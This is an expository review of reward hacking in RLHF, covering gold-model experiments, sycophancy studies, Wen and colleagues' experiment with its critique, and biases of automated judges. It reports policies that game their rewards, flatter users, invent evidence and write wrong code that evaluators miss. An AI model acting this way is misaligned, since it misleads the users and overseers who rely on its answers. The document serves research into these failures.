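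Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their internal weights. With small reward models, neither method was better than using only the latest model. With reward models about twice as large, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling the data.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, early damage persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that each round continues from the last, so the formula does not describe the procedure that worked best.

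A reward model can also be updated throughout the policy's training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tried this on mathematics problems with known answers, using a reward model that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. At each step, a checking program picks out a correct solution, another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model trains on the pair. The program suits this purpose because 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct, although it accepts only 63% of correct solutions.

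Accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems gives a measure of true quality that no judge's taste can distort.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

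With the fixed reward model, Qwen's rewards jumped to nearly the maximum at about step 120 while its accuracy on test problems collapsed, even though that reward model judged 89.4% of solutions correctly on a separate benchmark. Continuously updating the reward model prevented the collapse but barely changed its benchmark accuracy, which was about 89.7%. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once a policy is optimising against it.

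The checking program alone did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from access to correct answers. Developers have no such program for essays or advice.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with the text. After each policy update, it trains on pairs of answers that it had scored highest and lowest. In AlpacaEval 2's automated, length-corrected comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method won 34.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% when trained with a fixed reward model. A version that updated only the final scoring layer, without using the activations, reached 31.0%.

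The reward model's accuracy on existing comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is some evidence that the updates improved it. But Hong and colleagues' result shows why such accuracy is not enough, and Huang and colleagues did not track a gold score as optimisation increased. Their method can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because a false but appealing response that gets the top score becomes the winner in the model's next training pair. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Information from outside the policy and evaluator, such as Hong and colleagues' answer key, makes this less likely.

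### Errors that a gold model cannot reveal

A gold-model experiment can measure only how far the learned reward departs from the gold model, whose scores count as correct by definition. In the notation of true quality *T*, judge's bias *B* and reward-model error *E*, the experiment measures *E* and treats *T* + *B* as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also caution that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case the curves might not hold for human judges.

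In one of the experiment's examples, the gold model scores a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten outputs by learned reward was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 100 outputs, the small reward model picked a description of a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 outputs, the choice was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, so the experiment's measure counts it as an improvement on the correct answer.

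The remedies that work best in these experiments are larger reward models, more comparisons and repeated rounds. They all bring the learned reward closer to the gold model that supplies its training labels, so they don't correct the gold model's own errors. If the learned reward copied the gold model perfectly, the gold score would never start to fall, even as the policy converged on whatever the gold model overrates.

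The problem with human teachers predates chatbots. In early work on learning from human comparisons, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned only to appear to grasp it. The people watching approved, so collecting more of their judgements would have reinforced this behaviour.

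## Studies of human judges

Gold-model experiments leave out the judge's bias, *B*, so researchers have to study people to measure it. Some search past comparisons for features that the winning answers share. Others show people answers already known to be right or wrong and count how many of the wrong ones the people accept.

### Features of winning answers

A comparison records which answer the judge preferred but usually not why. Lambert points out that a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the judge's culture and the effects of the interface into one number. A policy can raise that number through whichever of these is easiest to change.

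A policy can easily make its answers longer or more confident in tone. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models overvalued long summaries. Wen and colleagues cite a similar case from Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in which a policy wrote longer but worse answers after training on a reward model fitted to upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Wen and colleagues also cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) for evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are worded assertively.

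These features tend to occur together, since a long answer may also be more confident and more polite. To separate their effects, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted the model

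$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big),$$

where φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of unseen judgements correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

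No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although its exact rank depended on the method of analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but when two answers were equally truthful, the workers leaned towards the one that agreed with the user.

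A small preference among judges can still have a large effect on a policy. If judges choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the fitted scores differ by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the agreeable answer's odds by *e*^2.4, or about 11.

Real training is less predictable, because the reward also depends on features other than agreement. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also built a less sycophantic scorer by giving the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Choosing the best of several answers with this scorer gave more truthful results than choosing with the original, so the original had sometimes scored less truthful answers above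 more truthful ones.

#### Agreement with claims that are wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, sort each claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, their grading method matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons.

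| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | Users of the website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Judges' overall preference for agreement is modest, and in HH-RLHF and Arena much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, judges favoured agreement by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, they favoured it by only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment they slightly preferred the answer that pushed back, by 2.3 points. In Arena, however, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points for these invalid claims,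 larger than for valid factual ones. The Arena gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while the HH-RLHF gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also warn that even when annotators' preferences are appropriate, a policy trained on a dataset in which most users are right may learn that agreement earns reward and keep agreeing with users who are wrong.

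The three datasets have different prompts, answers and judges, so the comparison doesn't prove that the way of collecting judgements caused the differences. It does suggest that *B* is not a fixed property of people. An Arena user votes for whichever answer they like, while an annotator at work has instructions to follow. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow those instructions or their own values, and whether their judgements carry over to ordinary users.

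### Experiments on agreeable answers

Preference data can show that judges prefer agreeable answers, but those answers might have been better in ways that the analysts missed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately varying agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, each participant imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

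Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic source more and were more willing to return to it. After reading the endorsements, they were 25% to 62% surer that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. In the first two experiments, the Reddit verdict provides a standard independent of the participants' ratings, though it reflects the norms of one online community. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so some apparently mistook agreement for good judgement.

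Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so dislike of criticism could explain part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

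People can therefore prefer a sycophantic chatbot without thinking that its advice is better. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The sycophantic one got higher ratings for emotional support but not for practical advice or new perspectives. A single comparison records only that the sycophantic answer won, not which kind of support it was better at, so a reward model fitted to it will give that answer a higher score overall.

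Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy as well as approval. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy above agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. Each version answered factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

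| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Not significantly different from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Significantly above accuracy-first for respect and satisfaction |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Significantly above accuracy-first for respect and satisfaction |

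The average rating for respect was 3.66 for the accuracy-first version and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. However, additional sycophancy did not raise ratings above those of the ordinary model. This may be partly because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, it agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

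The raters never saw the factual test, so Naveed and Fain did not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Their instructions to the model changed its warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from the same four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

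#### Whether people notice

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' average sycophancy ratings were more than two standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. Judges asked only to choose the better answer may not look for sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who did a technical task with the help of a more or a less sycophantic chatbot saw no difference between the two in helpfulness or reliability, but felt that they had improved more with the less sycophantic one.

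One participant in that study wrongly believed that a model was not overfitting, meaning that it had not merely memorised its training data. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly disagreed, but the participant was unconvinced and gave it a low reliability rating for disagreeing. If used as training data, that judgement would have taught a reward model to penalise a correct answer.

Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

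### What agreement between judges can show

Developers usually check their judges by measuring how often the judges agree with each other. These rates, which ranged from 63% to 77% in the projects described earlier, mainly measure consistency. Two judges who each pick the better answer 84% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will agree in 73% of cases (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors. Two judges who each pick the longer answer 84% of the time, regardless of quality, will also agree in 73% of cases, so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate which kind of judge they have.

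Agreement with researchers is slightly more informative, because they know what they want from the model and may read more carefully. But they are reading the same text, and a well-written falsehood can fool them too.

InstructGPT's test with new judges has a similar limit. It could detect overfitting to one contractor's fondness for bullet points, but if almost everyone likes bullet points, new judges will reward them too. To find a weakness that all judges share, developers need to know which answers are correct.

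### An experiment with known right answers

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether RLHF makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the first, the policy read a passage from the QuALITY dataset, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. In the second, the policy wrote a program for a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

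The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on human-written answers and arguments for the reading task, and Deepseek-Coder-7B on correct solutions for the programming task. They then trained each policy with PPO. The experiment had three arms, each with a different reward:

- The first reading arm used a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Arena.
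- The second reading arm used a task-specific reward model fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on individual answers and their arguments.
- The programming arm gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 to the rest.

The reward in the programming arm was meant to imitate human judges. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

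Wen and colleagues evaluated the policies on 250 sampled questions for each task. For the reading task, they hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, gave them practice questions, and kept the 35 who did well enough. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. They gave their confidence that each output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

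| Arm | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any arm, and in the Arena arm it fell by 1.8 points. A developer who relied on the evaluators would have seen an improvement in all three. After RLHF, the evaluators in the task-specific arm were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its increase does not come from a change in which questions the policy could answer.

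Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the arm, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators did not cause the result. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540).

After RLHF, the policies' wrong outputs were harder to catch. Before it, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence, which sometimes included statistics, was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF version had passed 58.3% of the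 official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

#### A control trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than in the main experiments. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, therefore explains the main result.

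The control is harder to interpret for the reading task. Its reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not improve the arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to mark "unsure", which did not count as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from weaker arguments rather than better-calibrated evaluators. In the programming task, evaluators did become better calibrated.

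#### New judges, same mistake

None of the evaluators had supplied the Arena comparisons, so the Arena arm also tested the policy with judges who had no part in its training. These judges approved of its answers more often, just as new contractors had approved of InstructGPT.

In Wen and colleagues' programming results, much of the evaluators' agreement had nothing to do with correctness. One evaluator's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with another's, but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. The rest must come from something else that they all responded to. The two-test reward is a good candidate, because it correlated with their verdicts at 0.59.

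### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues' claim that their pipeline was standard has drawn the most serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy was trained on shortened passages. QuALITY's passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened training passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither reward model was given any of the passage, so neither could check an argument against it.

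A policy in this position can rarely work out the right answer, but it can still learn to argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The pre-RLHF policy that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena arm with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to stress evidence and verified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas Wen and colleagues had found no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most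 of the gain in accuracy. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the decline, but Chandna and colleagues did not test which.

In Chandna and colleagues' version, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted those answers more readily than before. This is possible because a policy can become more persuasive when it is wrong even as it becomes more accurate overall.

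Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to study what happens when supervision is poor. They said they had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that leaving out the passage imitated judges who have no time to check a long text. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

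The reply is persuasive about intent but less so about realism. A reward model without the passage cannot check anything, whereas even a hurried judge can look up a quotation. The original paper also omitted that the reward models lacked the passage and that the policy saw only a fragment, so readers could not take either into account. The Arena arm does show that a policy trained on a reward that cannot detect errors can learn to write arguments that fool people who have the full text but little time. But it gives a poor estimate of how often this would happen in a well-run project.

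The programming arm provides stronger evidence. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and lost their endings, and the policy's 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, that arm's reward was a pair of simple tests, not comparisons, so it supports the claim about comparisons only by analogy. The arm that was plainly trained on pairwise preferences has the serious flaw.

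There is little evidence from newer models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace scenario the policy made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This result is about the wording of answers and doesn't show how often readers would be fooled. Much stronger models will make fewer mistakes on tasks like QuALITY, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. No study described here has repeated Wen and colleagues' human evaluation on such a model.

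Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback, including OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. They doubt that the experiment shows much about training on paid annotators' judgements, which they consider importantly different.

### Better judges, more time and more help

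If hurried judges are the problem, developers could train them better, pay them more, give them more time or provide them with tools. Wen and colleagues had already screened their evaluators and paid them for accuracy. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, so a perfect evaluator who used the full three minutes on each question would have earned $60 an hour. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. Careful recruitment and good pay did not solve the problem at these time limits, although the study didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

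Evaluators would probably do much better on the reading task with more time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so careful readers can judge these questions well. But labeling a whole training set that carefully would take too long. If three people each spent 15 minutes on each of the 8,525 answers in the task-specific training set, the work would take about 6,400 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

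Developers have large budgets for this work. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, but adds that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Extra time also helps less when a judge lacks the necessary expertise, since someone who can't follow a proof in 10 minutes may not follow it in an hour.

Careful judgements are also of little use if the reward model can't learn what they were based on. The people whose judgements were used for the task-specific reward had no time limit and had been asked to do their best, yet acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points in that arm. Those people had not seen the whole story either, but in the original project they had debates between models or a tool that verified quotations, and the reward model had neither. Chandna and colleagues' rerun supports this explanation, since accuracy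 rose sharply once the reward model had access to the story.

Better ways of collecting comparisons can reduce some biases without taking more time. The small preference for agreement in Community Alignment is encouraging, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend broader groups of annotators. They also suggest measuring how strongly a dataset rewards agreement with false or unsupported claims, then reweighting it before training. This works only for biases that developers know about and can label.

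Researchers have tried to help judges notice more by dividing a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model write critiques, and having two models debate in front of the judge. Results for debate are mixed. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues also note that most of this research has not tested its tools on subtle, misleading errors.

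Ordinary errors are a poor substitute for such a test. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study already had a useful tool, the ability to run the code on any input, but RLHF still produced wrong programs that passed the programmers' tests. An automatic detector that used a model's internal activations also did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' policy, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

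When developers train a policy on assisted judgements, it earns reward for any error that the judge and the tool both miss. A tool that catches most of the current policy's errors might therefore catch fewer after another round of training. To test this, researchers could train one policy on unaided judgements and another on assisted ones, then have experts with unlimited time count the mistakes in each policy's outputs.

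## Studies of automated judges used for both training and evaluation

Developers who can't afford enough careful human judgements often have a language model make the comparisons. The same model, or a closely related one, may then grade the trained policy. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy learns to give such answers and its grades go up.

### How a language model compares two answers

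An automated judge works from a prompt that contains the user's request, both answers and instructions on what to look for, such as accuracy or relevance. It replies with the name of the better answer, a score for each, or a probability that one is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The AlpacaEval benchmark has 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each with the answer of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is

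$$\text{win rate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m,z_b,x)\big],$$

where *f* is the judge's probability that the model's answer *z*_m beats the baseline's answer *z*_b on instruction *x*. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

Judges may also favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this position bias among the most studied faults of automated judges. Suppose that coming first adds 1 to an answer's Bradley-Terry score. Each of two equally good answers then wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, so averaging the two orders gives the correct 50%. An answer that is better by 1 wins 88% of the time in first place and 50% in second, for an average of 69%, when it would win 73% without the bias. Averaging the two orders removes the unfair advantage but slightly understates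 real differences in quality. If the judge only names a winner and picks whichever answer comes first both times, developers can record a tie and count it as half a win. AlpacaEval halves the number of judgments by choosing one order at random for each instruction.

### One simulated arena for training and grading

In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft and Tsinghua University built an imitation of Arena that used a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as the judge in place of users. They gave the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and it scored each answer from 1 to 10. They estimate that it could make a million comparisons in six days on sixteen processors, while Arena's users had needed about a year.

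An automated judge compared answers from the policy being trained, WizardLM-β-7B, with answers from three other models. When the policy lost, the winning answer became an example for supervised fine-tuning. Further comparisons supplied pairs of winning and losing answers for DPO and for the reward model used in PPO. The same judge then graded the policy on 2,000 separate prompts, and the best-scoring version entered the next round of comparisons.

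The policy's Elo score rose from 871 to 1274 over three rounds, with 343 of the 403 points coming in the first round. Luo and colleagues report that the judge's ranking of existing models had a 99% rank correlation with Arena's. But WizardLM-β had no Arena rating, so this figure excludes the only models trained on the judge's verdicts. Individual scores can also differ substantially between judges even when the rank correlation is high. Rankings by Llama-3 and GPT-4 had a 99% correlation with each other, yet Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 68 points higher when Llama-3 was the judge, the largest change among 17 models.

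Tests with fixed answers show that much of the improvement was real. The policy's average score on four such tests, including the MMLU test of general knowledge, rose from 57.8% to 68.1%. The judge's contribution is less clear, because the policy started from only 10,000 training conversations and had much left to learn. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the policy reached 1108 Elo points with 10,000 examples picked with the judge's help, compared with 1072 with 10,000 picked at random.

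### Length and how to correct for it

An automated judge's preference for long answers is easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and had AlpacaEval's judge compare the results with the baseline model's ordinary answers. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

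To remove the effect, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The difference θ_m − θ_b measures how much better model *m* is than the baseline overall. Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence has less effect than the first. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard for the baseline, where γ_x is the difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives a prediction of what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long.

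Suppose a model has an overall advantage of 0.2 and a length coefficient φ of 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. On an instruction of average difficulty, where the last term is zero, it wins 69% of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to 55%.

After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's users also tend to favor long answers, so closer agreement with them is only partial evidence of accuracy.

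The correction left some room for manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long the model was told to make its answers. The correction also changes only the evaluation, so a policy trained on the judge's raw verdicts still learns to write at length. In addition, a developer has to suspect a bias before including it in the regression.

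### Favouring its own answers and those of its students

Judges can also favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared several models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves.

A judge that scores its own answers above a rival's may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement of the same answers from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answers 8.5 and a rival's 7, the apparent bias is 1.5 points. If the gold judgement of its own answers is 8, only 0.5 of that is bias. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the gold judgement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family, and models that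 behave like them.

A similar problem can arise even when no model grades itself. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on one model's outputs and graded by that model or a related one. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The models that wrote the training answers then judged these "students" against each other in pairs.

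The leakage score measures how much better each student does before its own teacher than before the other student's teacher. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives student *i*, the excess for student *i* is

$$\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-A}{A},\qquad A=\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)+\mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2},$$

and the score is the average excess for the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%. If the bias is symmetrical, that means a student wins about 62% of comparisons before its own teacher and 38% before the other. Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, the score was about zero.

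| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second row matters in practice because developers seldom disclose where their training data came from. A judge's style can pass through an intermediate model without anyone intending it.

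These students had imitated their teachers' answers. When Li and colleagues instead trained students on human-written answers and then used DPO on the teachers' comparisons, the score fell to 5.2%. This setting is closer to RLHF, and the small score is reassuring, but it comes from a single pair of teachers. The score also shows that judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is wrong.

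The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers, so they probably did not favour those answers because they recognised them. The answers did differ detectably, since a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Training a model to judge

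*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that the Indian company Gnani.AI trained for an experimental version of its model. Two language models wrote answers to prompts in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and Gemini Flash rated which answer was better on a seven-point scale, producing about 98,000 labelled pairs. Gnani.AI added other comparisons and showed the judge every pair in both orders.

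The judge, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, reasons about the two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and then has to rank one above the other. Reinforcement learning gives it 4 points for ranking the correct answer higher and subtracts

$$1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)+0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)\big],$$

where *d*_r is the error in how strongly it preferred the winner, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the errors in the two helpfulness scores. *H* is the Huber loss, half the squared error for small errors and a straight line for large ones. A judge that picks the right answer but is one step out on the ranking and on one score earns 4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 3.1. It loses 0.5 if its scores contradict its ranking, and a verdict that the software can't read costs 8 points.

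The penalties provide a training signal even when all the judge's attempts pick the same winner, which happened in 78% of cases. An attempt counts as correct if it agrees with the label, but Raj and colleagues did not check the Indian-language labels against human preferences. The judge can therefore learn from Gemini Flash's mistaken labels as well as its good ones.

To train a policy, one study sampled 16 answers to each prompt, arranged them in a ring, and had an automated judge compare each answer with its neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears first in one comparison and second in the other, so neither position gives it an overall advantage.

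### Do tests of judges predict better policies?

Most benchmarks for judges and reward models work like RewardBench. RM-Bench includes a hard portion in which the worse answer has the better style, and JudgeBench tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. Gnani.AI's judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge nine times its size. It scored 88.3 on a subset of JudgeBench, but only 83.7 when the researchers limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict.

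Evidence is mixed on whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that higher-scoring reward models were better at picking the best of several answers to mathematics and programming problems. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested six reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, and the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on later tests. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-*n* selection but still produce weaker policies with PPO.

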